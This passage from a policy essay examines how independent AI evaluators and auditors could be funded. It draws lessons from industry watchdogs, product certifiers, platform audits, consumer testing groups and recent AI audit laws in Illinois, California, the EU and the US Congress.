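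The duty to report to the agency has outlasted three changes of owner and an insolvency. BHP sold Ekati in 2013, and the new owner, Dominion Diamond Mines, sought protection from its creditors in April 2020. That July, Dominion still sent *Ekati Diamond Mine* (2020), a summary of its annual report, to the agency's chair as well as to regulators. The insolvency led to a sale to Arctic Canadian Diamond Company in 2021, and Burgundy Diamond Mines bought Arctic Canadian in 2023. The agency was still among the recipients of the later edition, *Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025).

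A duty to pay is harder to preserve when a company becomes insolvent, because the watchdog may have to compete with other creditors for payment. AI developers with heavy losses could run out of money quickly. An agreement could require the developer to keep a year's funding in a separate account that its creditors cannot reach. It could also bind any company that buys the developer or its models.

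The agreement should also fund the evaluator for as long as the model is in significant use. Diavik, a neighbouring diamond mine that has finished production, has a similar company-funded watchdog. In June 2026 a member of the territory's legislature said that the environment minister was considering closing the watchdog, which would end the company's duty to fund it (NWT Hansard). But an abandoned mine can still pollute water. Similarly, people may go on using an AI model after its developer stops selling it, especially if they have downloaded its weights.

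### Vehicle makers and a government as joint payers

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers founded it in 1980, when neither side trusted the other's research on exhaust fumes. The EPA and the companies normally each provide about half of the institute's core budget of roughly $10 million a year, and the companies divide their half according to sales. Unlike Alyeska, the companies have no permanent legal duty to pay.

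The two sponsors agreed on the first board, chaired by Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. Directors are independent of both sponsors. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews it and publishes its comments alongside the results. The sponsors may suggest subjects, but they cannot choose the researchers or suppress a study. The institute doesn't recommend regulations, which makes it easier for both sides to accept its findings.

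Each sponsor has had to accept unwelcome findings. In the 1990s industry groups challenged two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and demanded the underlying data. The institute had an independent team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. Two years later, researchers on another of the institute's projects found that standard statistical software had exaggerated their estimate of how many deaths followed a rise in particle pollution. The institute published corrections that reduced the estimate by a third to a half. This was awkward for the EPA, which was reviewing its pollution limits at the time.

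When two sponsors pay equal shares, an offended sponsor can withdraw only half the money. But the institute would lose more than half its usefulness, because the remaining sponsor's opponents would stop trusting its results. If the EPA left, for example, the institute would depend on vehicle makers for its funding, even though it was created to settle arguments with them.

That risk has grown. The White House proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by more than half, and in July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its main research office. In January 2026 Congress cut the budget by only about 4 per cent, but the institute has no permanent legal claim to a share of it. A joint fund for AI evaluation would be safer if each side had to give two years' notice before leaving, and if the companies still had to pay after the public partner left.

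### What developers' voluntary funds lack

AI developers already pay for some outside safety work and give evaluators free computing credits. The largest joint scheme is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund makes grants for research on testing AI models and on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

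An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over management. A pooled grant still gives each company less influence than a direct payment would, but the companies' own industry body now handles the money.

| Protection | Prince William Sound council | Ekati agency | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund |
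|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep paying | As long as oil flows | Under the environmental agreement | Only for current commitments | None after the initial pledges |
| Payer's role in governance | None | Joint say over three of seven directors | Sponsors chose the first board together | Developers' industry body manages the fund |
| Access | The company's facilities | The company's reports and plans | Seldom needed from sponsors | No general right to unreleased models |
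| Penalty for not paying | Spill plans lose their approval | Breach of an agreement with governments | None | None |

The fund's initial sum would have paid for the Alaskan council for less than two and a half years. The fund suits one-off research projects better than an evaluator that has to test each new model. It also doesn't change who controls access. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment, but lets developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go.

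Funds that belong to a single company can be even less durable. In December 2023, OpenAI, in partnership with Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme the following May, and it had no obligation to offer a second round.

### What could make a developer sign

Alyeska turned down a citizens' group before the spill and accepted one within three months of it. Companies elsewhere have had less reason to accept one. Congress said in 1990 that other major American oil terminals should eventually have similar programmes, but in 2015 the council's president wrote that nobody had successfully copied the model outside that part of Alaska. *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (Lewis, 2026) still argues for creating one on the Gulf Coast. Rather than wait for a disaster, a government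 can draft an agreement in advance and use it when a company needs something.

No known agreement yet requires an AI developer to fund a permanent outside evaluator on these terms. The routes below are inferred from other industries.

**A legal settlement.** A regulator that sued a developer over a serious incident could settle in return for long-term funding of an evaluator. The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies similarly funded a foundation that discouraged young people from smoking. But the settlement barred the foundation from vilifying tobacco companies, and one of them, Lorillard, used this clause to attack the foundation's advertisements. The foundation won in Delaware's Supreme Court in 2006, after years of dispute. Most of the payments had stopped after 2003, because they were required only while the companies that signed held almost the whole cigarette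 market. An AI settlement should not restrict an evaluator's tone more than defamation law does, or tie its income to a developer's market share.

A government may not need a lawsuit to get a binding agreement if a company wants its consent. In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to complete a corporate restructuring. These included safety oversight by a committee of its non-profit parent's board. The officials could also have asked for an outside evaluator.

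**A data-centre permit.** Developers need land, electricity and water, so even a country with no frontier developer may have something to bargain with. The Ekati case suggests that governments should negotiate before construction, since a company that already has its permit has little reason to accept new conditions. But planning law often limits conditions to the effects of the building itself, such as noise or water use, so a court might reject a demand that the owner pay for tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The owner may also be a cloud company that rents the computers to someone else. A separate investment agreement, in which the government offers cheap power or tax relief, would give both sides more freedom to include evaluation.

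**A public contract.** A government that buys AI services for its ministries could require the supplier to pay 1 per cent of the contract's value to an independent evaluator. A contract worth $100 million a year would fund a team costing $1 million a year. The supplier would probably add some of the charge to its price, so taxpayers would pay part of it. The contract would entitle the evaluator to the money and could also require the supplier to give it access to each new model before the ministries used it. But the government could drop the requirement when it renewed the contract, particularly if the evaluator had embarrassed the officials who chose the supplier. A procurement law that applied the same clause to every large AI contract would make this harder.

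## Audits paid for by the company being audited

A certification law covers a whole market, unlike a binding agreement between one company and one watchdog. It forbids companies from selling a product or running a machine until an approved tester has checked it. An accreditor, usually a public body, approves the testers, and each company hires one of them. The companies' fees pay for the testing, so a government needs no donors and little tax money.

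If a law required ten AI developers to each buy a $3 million audit every year, the $30 million in fees would support three evaluators of METR's size. But each evaluator would have only three or four clients, and losing one would cost it about 30 per cent of its income. The developers would also choose their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did when audit firms were falsifying readings. European product certifiers have worked under similar pressure for decades, with mixed results.

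### Boilers, cars and breast implants

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, Germany. The following January about twenty boiler owners founded an association that employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers. In the early 1870s Prussia exempted members of such associations from inspection by state officials, which gave owners a reason to join and pay. The associations later inspected lifts, electrical equipment and cars, and became known as TÜV, from the German for "technical inspection association".

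The early associations had an advantage over today's testing firms because many owners jointly paid each inspector's salary, and an owner who disliked a verdict usually had no rival association to turn to. Germany opened car inspections to competitors around 1990, so drivers can now choose. However, a company that inspects millions of cars depends less on any one driver than a neighbourhood garage does, and it has a much more valuable licence to lose. TÜV SÜD, the largest of the modern TÜV companies, had revenue of more than €3 billion in 2024, most of it from fees. In 2023 the TÜV companies set up a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, to prepare for certifying AI.

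The EU uses the same system for medical devices. The maker of a high-risk device hires a "notified body", a certifier approved by a national authority. TÜV Rheinland, another TÜV company, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants.

From about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality-management system and reviewed its design documents, which described the approved gel. According to the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. Those records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Employees hid the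 industrial gel before each visit. In March 2010 the French medicines agency sent its own inspectors after noticing an increase in ruptured implants, and they uncovered the fraud.

The courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the question of patients' damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim that year, but accepted in a 2020 case that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon ruled against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent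 in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it.

The facts are consistent with TÜV Rheinland missing the fraud because the law required only a check of procedures. A certifier gains nothing from doing more, since extra tests cost money and surprise visits annoy the customer. Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland ignored the fraud to keep a client.

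Under a 2017 EU law, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The same lead auditor generally cannot work with a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The law also made it harder to qualify as a notified body. Too few certifiers qualified in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates. AI auditors are scarce too, so a strict accreditor could cause a similar shortage.

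### The yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest online platforms pay for the European Commission's supervision, also makes them buy an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the platform has met its legal duties, such as removing illegal content and assessing the risks its service creates. The platform chooses the auditor and pays it, within certain limits:

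- The fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor cannot have sold the platform related consulting in the previous 12 months, or do so in the next 12.
- The same auditor cannot serve a platform for more than ten years in a row.

The first reports came out in November 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The platforms do not normally disclose what they pay, so it is hard to judge whether the fees cover thorough work. In Gujarat, by contrast, the low price of an audit was an early sign that firms were skipping measurements.

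EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The DSA restricts the consulting, but not the other audits, that an auditor can do for the same company, so EY could in theory lose far more than the fee for a platform audit if it offended either company. There is no evidence that this affected its conclusions.

Auditors reported that several platforms, including X, had failed to meet some of their duties. Researchers and campaign groups had two main complaints about the audits. Where the law was vague, auditors often measured a platform against benchmarks the platform had written itself. Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed questions. Both problems could recur in AI audits, where standards are even less settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's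 *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

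Illinois SB 315 requires audits of companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, then hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its plan. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

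The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois created no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. An auditor must be competent, have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety, and share no financial interest with the developer. Malackowski and Malackowski have a financial interest in the subject because they co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, but they describe the gap accurately.

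They also argue that specialist evaluators may not qualify because many have research relationships with developers, "the one arrangement the statute forbids". This overstates the rule, because a joint research project does not necessarily give either side a financial interest in the other. Free computing credits are a harder case. METR refuses developers' money but uses their tokens, so it would need to know how Illinois treats such credits.

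The Illinois audit shares the PIP certificate's weakness of mainly checking procedures. A developer with a weak safety plan could follow it and pass. The auditor can recommend improvements but is not required by law to decide whether the model is safe.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. It suggests they review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret, applies to the audit. This gives developers a strong reason to prefer an auditor that describes problems mildly or puts little in writing.

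### California prepares the auditors

California has done the reverse of Illinois. Two laws from September 2026 set rules for auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) lets them charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Each year, they must report any funding changes that could affect their independence. The agency can suspend or remove an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses, among other failings.

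Early versions of the bill gave developers a strong commercial reason to buy an assessment, because certification would have protected them against claims for injury or property damage. At first it would have been a full defence, and later it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence in court. This is better for injured people, because a developer cannot buy protection from a lenient certifier, but it leaves the new organisations with fewer likely customers.

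The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI-related laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors pay a yearly fee that covers the cost of the register. They cannot audit systems they helped to design or operate, or assign an audit to anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Accountants can follow their own professional rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

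The legislature weakened one protection. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so the day after the work ends, a developer could hire the person who approved its safety controls. Because the field has so few experts, a developer might value hiring that person more than the audit itself.

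In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026), industry groups that opposed AB 1405 called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delay, but they were right that the field lacked common standards and enough resources. California's register could help with standards, but it will do little about resources unless companies are required to buy audits.

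Virginia is the third state with a law on the subject. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study a licensing system for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could take up a licensing bill in early 2027.

### A licence from Washington

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine a duty to buy audits with a licence for some auditors. It would set two levels of scrutiny, based on a developer's size over the previous three years.

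| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough |
| How often | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
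| Who may do it | Any competent auditor without a shared financial interest | A verifier with a federal licence |

Very large developers would have to undergo both kinds of check. The second avoids the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because a verifier would have to say whether the safety plan was good enough. The verifier would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw it.

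Developers would choose and pay their auditors at both levels. In the yearly audits, the payment could not depend on the result. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and require them to disclose their funding. To get a licence, a verifier would have to prove its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is an odd requirement for a business whose income would come from a handful of AI companies. The bill seems to allow for this difficulty, since it would require Congress's audit office to report every year on threats to verifiers' independence and on whether there are enough verifiers.

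The bill largely removes the threat of lawsuits against verifiers. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A negligence claim like the one that succeeded in Paris would fail. Immunity could attract small evaluators, which could not survive a billion-dollar claim, but it would leave the licensing office as almost the only body that could punish careless work.

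The office could revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to put criticism in writing. But the deterrent depends on a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered" one. It compares the bill unfavourably with a June draft that gave licensing to CAISI, the existing federal testing institute.

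Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls SB 813 the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, welcomes it as the start of a competitive marketplace. Leaving the methods flexible makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. Competition among verifiers is a more doubtful benefit when the customer wants to pass, as the vehicle inspections in New York suggest.

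On 15 September 2026 OpenAI announced support for parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic had also supported the Illinois law. Developers may prefer one federal system to many state ones, and paying for an audit costs them little compared with their spending on computing. Their support makes audits more likely, but is little evidence of whether the audits will be demanding.

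LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### External evaluators in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

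Under the safety chapter, developers must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer can skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it has searched early and in good faith, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

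The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow. A developer could set conditions so strict, or a fee so low, that few evaluators apply. The European AI Office could counter this by publishing each call's terms and number of applicants.

The developer chooses the evaluator. The code does not set a fee or specify who must pay, so a developer could use a company it pays, a donor-funded group or a public institute. The AI Office supervises the developers but does not license the evaluators. Under the code, developers should also give suitable outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. This reduces evaluators' costs but gives them no income.

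| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | No dedicated body |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Usually the company | Government Operations Agency |
| California's AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | The same agency, and the accountancy board for accountants |
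| Virginia's HB 797 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developer | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not specified | No licensing body |

### An auditor for the auditors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has proposed a more complete system. AVERI does not sell audits itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves.

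Level 1 is the best current practice. Auditors at this level depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 require methods that do not yet exist. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced developers.

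If PIP's certificate had been marked level 1, buyers would have known that the certifier had largely taken the company's word for what was in the implants. The levels would be less useful if developers advertised "audited" in large letters and put the level in a footnote, so a law would need to require them to state the level prominently.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer might modify a model a week after the auditor finished, so some checks would run continuously, and a new release or serious incident would trigger others. This would also help auditors financially, because they could keep permanent staff instead of hiring for one large job each year. But the developer would become a permanent client that the auditor could hardly afford to lose.

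The proposal would control auditors through an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The non-profit would be modelled on the PCAOB, which American listed companies fund through a compulsory fee. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

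In its proposal, AVERI calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In a framework quoted in the California committee's analysis, Anthropic similarly recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California adopted this idea, even though a company that would have to undergo the audits had proposed it.

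### Companies that already sell evaluations

Some developers pay evaluators even though no law requires them to. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use or train them, started with grants and has added paid contracts with developers and governments. Its findings appear in the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular, an Israeli-founded company that tests models for cyberattack abilities, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors, nearly ten times what METR spent in 2024.

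Irregular is an encouraging example for a country with technical talent but few donors. A new company can raise money from investors, sell its services abroad and pay higher salaries than charities can. But investors expect growth, and the easiest way for a testing company with a few large customers to grow is to sell them more.

Commercial evaluators can reduce their dependence on developers by selling to the much larger number of companies that use AI. Banks and hospitals may want someone to test or monitor the agents they have installed, and insurers may start to require tests before they cover a company. An evaluator with 200 such customers could lose a developer's business without serious financial trouble. But if it also sold security tools to the developer, it could later have to judge its own product.

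Under voluntary contracts, developers pay only for the tests they want, and a developer that expects bad results can choose not to commission any. A legal duty to commission audits would remove that option. It would also bring in accounting firms, which know how to audit an organisation but would have to hire people who understand frontier models. In a small market, those firms might recruit from the existing evaluators.

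### Which safeguards the AI laws contain

Other industries have used six safeguards to make company-paid audits more honest. They differ in cost and in how well they have worked.

Accreditation deters auditors from slanting reports only if somebody checks the audits. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each worth $15 million over five years, and a harsh report adds a 20 per cent chance of losing one. An honest harsh report would then cost the auditor an expected $3 million. If it were caught slanting a report, it would lose its licence and therefore all three clients, worth $45 million. A 10 per cent chance of detection makes the expected penalty $4.5 million, which is enough to deter it. At 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $2.25 million, which is too little.

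**Back-checks** provide that chance of detection. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing for them, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments, and an understaffed office could leave the power unused, much as Gujarat's regulator never repeated measurements on site after the experiment. Congress could set a minimum and require a different verifier to repeat the work.

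**Rotation** limits how long an auditor can work with one client, so the two have less time to grow comfortable with each other. The DSA allows ten years, and American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to change every five. Rotation alone has a poor record. Gujarat's limit did not stop false reports, because a factory could choose another lenient firm.

**Bans on consulting** stop a client from rewarding an auditor with other work. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned more from the company for consulting and other services than for auditing. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. California's rule is narrower. It stops an auditor from reviewing its own work, but lets it sell the client unrelated services unless these would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

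**Fixed fees** prevent auditors from competing by doing less. **Random assignment** removes the client's choice altogether. None of the AI rules includes either.

| Safeguard | Illinois act | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | No | Register, plus voluntary state designation | Licence for verifiers of very large developers only | No |
| Fixed fees | No | No | No | No |
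| Rotation | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on consulting | Partial: no shared financial interest | Partial: no auditing of one's own work | Partial: no shared financial interest; further rules to follow | No |
| Random assignment | No | No | No | No |
| Back-checks | No | No | Optional | No |

Virginia's study could still recommend any of the six. Fixed fees and random assignment would also cost a government very little, because developers would keep paying for the audits. A public office would approve a list of auditors, set a fee high enough for thorough work, have the auditors declare any conflicts of interest, and then draw one at random for each developer. Illinois's audits do not begin until January 2028, so its legislature has a year to add such a rule.

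## Testing paid for by readers, buyers and insurers

People who rely on a test have good reason to want it to be accurate, because a buyer who trusts a false report ends up with a bad product and an insurer that trusts one pays unexpected claims. Readers and insurers have paid for large, independent testing programmes for decades, mostly covering products on open sale and common accidents. Frontier models are harder to test with this kind of funding, and the disasters that most worry AI evaluators have not happened yet.

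### Why readers wait for someone else to pay

Suppose a test of washing machines costs $50,000 and would save each of 10,000 buyers $20 by steering them away from bad machines. Together the buyers would gain $200,000, four times the cost of the test. But no single buyer would spend $50,000 to save $20, and once someone has published the result, other buyers can learn which machine won from a friend or a chatbot without paying. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A publisher that charges $20 must persuade a quarter of the buyers to pay just to recover its costs.

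Consumer organisations reduce the problem by selling memberships that cover hundreds of tests and by reserving the detailed scores for members. This works for rankings, which readers consult before buying something, but it works badly for warnings. The findings that matter most for public safety are therefore among the hardest to sell. If an evaluator found that a chatbot gave usable instructions for a nerve agent, for example, the news would spread within hours, and the evaluator should want it to.

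### Two consumer groups and their accounts

Consumer Reports in the United States and Which? in Britain are among the largest reader-funded testing organisations. The table draws on Consumer Reports' *Financials* and Which?'s *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The figure for Which?'s donations comes from the Charity Commission's *Consumers' Association*.

| | Consumer Reports, year to May 2025 | Which?, year to June 2025 |
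|---|---|---|
| Income | $244.4 million | £83.7 million |
| Subscriptions and other trading | $208.3 million (85%) | £81.5 million (97%) |
| Donations | $32.5 million (13%) | £30,000 (under 0.1%) |
| Spending on content or research | $97.4 million (40% of spending) | £11.7 million (14% of spending) |
| Members | 4.6 million, down about 5% | 500,000, down 4.1% |

Neither organisation gives a separate figure for testing, and the two percentages are not directly comparable. Consumer Reports' 40 per cent covers all its content, including journalism. Which?'s 14 per cent covers testing and investigations, but some of the cost of producing its reviews may be counted as trading costs.

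Finding people who will pay is expensive. Consumer Reports spent $66.7 million on marketing and fundraising, 27 per cent of its total spending. It earns about $45 in sales per member. At that rate, an AI evaluator of METR's size would need about 180,000 members to cover its costs. If it spent only 40 per cent of its budget on content, as Consumer Reports does, it would need about 450,000 members to fund the same work, nearly as many as Which? has after almost seventy years.

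Both groups are also losing members. Consumer Reports' sales have fallen every year since 2022, when they were $223.3 million (*Financial Statements 2023*, 2023). Which? reports that growing use of AI has significantly changed how people find reviews, and it expects the shift to continue. Chatbots make free riding easier when they repeat a verdict without sending the reader to the website.

Which? has made up the difference with money from businesses. In one year, its non-subscription income rose from £18 million to £21 million, about a quarter of its trading income. Some of this comes from companies that pay to advertise a "Best Buy" award, which carries the same risks as Stiftung Warentest's licences. Some comes from commissions when readers buy a product or switch supplier through Which?'s links. Commissions give the publisher a reason to want readers to buy something, even when the best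 advice is to keep what they have. Australia's consumer group, CHOICE, also gets most of its income from members and supplements it with donations and logo licences.

Neither group needs a manufacturer's permission to test its products. Consumer Reports sends anonymous shoppers who pay full retail price. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model in the same way, as Consumer Reports has done. In March 2025 it assessed six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had consented. But nobody can buy an unreleased model, so an evaluator that depends on readers could usually test a product only after the public had started using it.

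### One test for thirty countries

Washing machines and phones are much the same in many countries, so national consumer groups can share the cost of testing them. International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a non-profit owned by its members, has organised joint tests since 1990. It has more than 30 members, some with fewer than 10,000 subscribers. It runs over 60 large ones a year and uses about 50 independent laboratories. If ten groups split the cost of a €50,000 test equally, each pays €5,000 and can spend the rest of its budget on products sold only in its own country.

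ICRT's *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing* sets out three classes of membership, with annual fees in 2021 of €143,424 for the top class, €33,032 for the middle one (€14,682 outside Europe) and €6,000 for the lowest. Members may not carry advertising or take money from political causes. They may accept subsidies that do not influence what they publish, so a state-funded consumer council can join.

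Members must also make readers register, subscribe or pay to see joint results, because a result that one group gave away would be worthless to the others. AI evaluators could copy this system by sharing the cost of a common test and selling the detailed comparisons that ministries and companies use to choose a model, but they would need to publish urgent warnings about dangerous faults immediately.

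### Insurers with fires and crashes to pay for

In 1893 insurers were worried about the electric lighting at the Chicago World's Fair, where new and poorly understood wiring ran through temporary buildings. They sent a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The following year, with insurers' support, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested wires, fuses and other equipment for fire risk.

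Insurers gain nothing from a flattering test result, because they lose money when a test understates a risk and lose customers when it overstates one. Suppose a test puts a customer's yearly chance of a $1 million claim at 2 per cent, and the insurer charges a premium of $30,000. If the true chance is 6 per cent, the insurer should expect to pay out $60,000 a year and lose $30,000. If the test instead puts a 2 per cent risk at 6 per cent, the insurer asks for more than $60,000 and a rival with better information takes the customer. Insurers eventually learn from claims which way a test was wrong.

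Insurance money started UL, but by about 1917 fees from manufacturers covered its costs. Manufacturers wanted UL's label because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. UL Solutions, the commercial part of the organisation, sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and still earns most of its money from the companies whose products it tests.

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for all its work. It crashes cars into barriers and publishes the ratings free of charge. A sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects insurers' claims by make and model, which makes it possible to check whether cars with a particular safety feature or a good rating do better on the road. In 1994 the claims showed that antilock brakes were not reducing losses, although many people had expected them to and some insurers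 were giving discounts for them. A 2011 IIHS study of real crashes found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-crash tests were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor".

The IIHS has also caught manufacturers designing for the test. In 2012 it began crashing the driver's side front corner of vehicles into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their vehicles. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one earned a good rating. AI evaluators likewise need enough money and freedom to invent new tests.

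Insurers can afford to give the ratings away because each large insurer saves so much on claims. If a $10 million testing programme cuts the industry's claims by $200 million, an insurer with 10 per cent of the market saves $20 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole programme alone. Competition later passes part of the saving to drivers, but an insurer still has a far stronger incentive to fund testing than one person choosing a car.

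Insurers' interests do not always match the public's. Some American motorists' groups distrust the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's support for speed cameras because insurers can use traffic tickets to justify higher premiums. That objection is stronger against the institute's lobbying than against its crash tests, whose results can be checked against deaths and insurance claims.

### Who pays for AI rankings

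Several companies publish free rankings of AI models and sell more detailed information. AI developers provide much of their money, so these companies are less like consumer magazines than they first appear.

Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, has tested more than 500 models, comparing their abilities, speed and price. It sells subscriptions to businesses and private tests to AI companies, according to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, an outline of an interview with the company's founders. The founders also describe a "mystery shopper" policy intended to prevent manipulation. As with Consumer Reports' anonymous shoppers, the supplier does not know who is buying, so it cannot give the tester a better product than other customers get.

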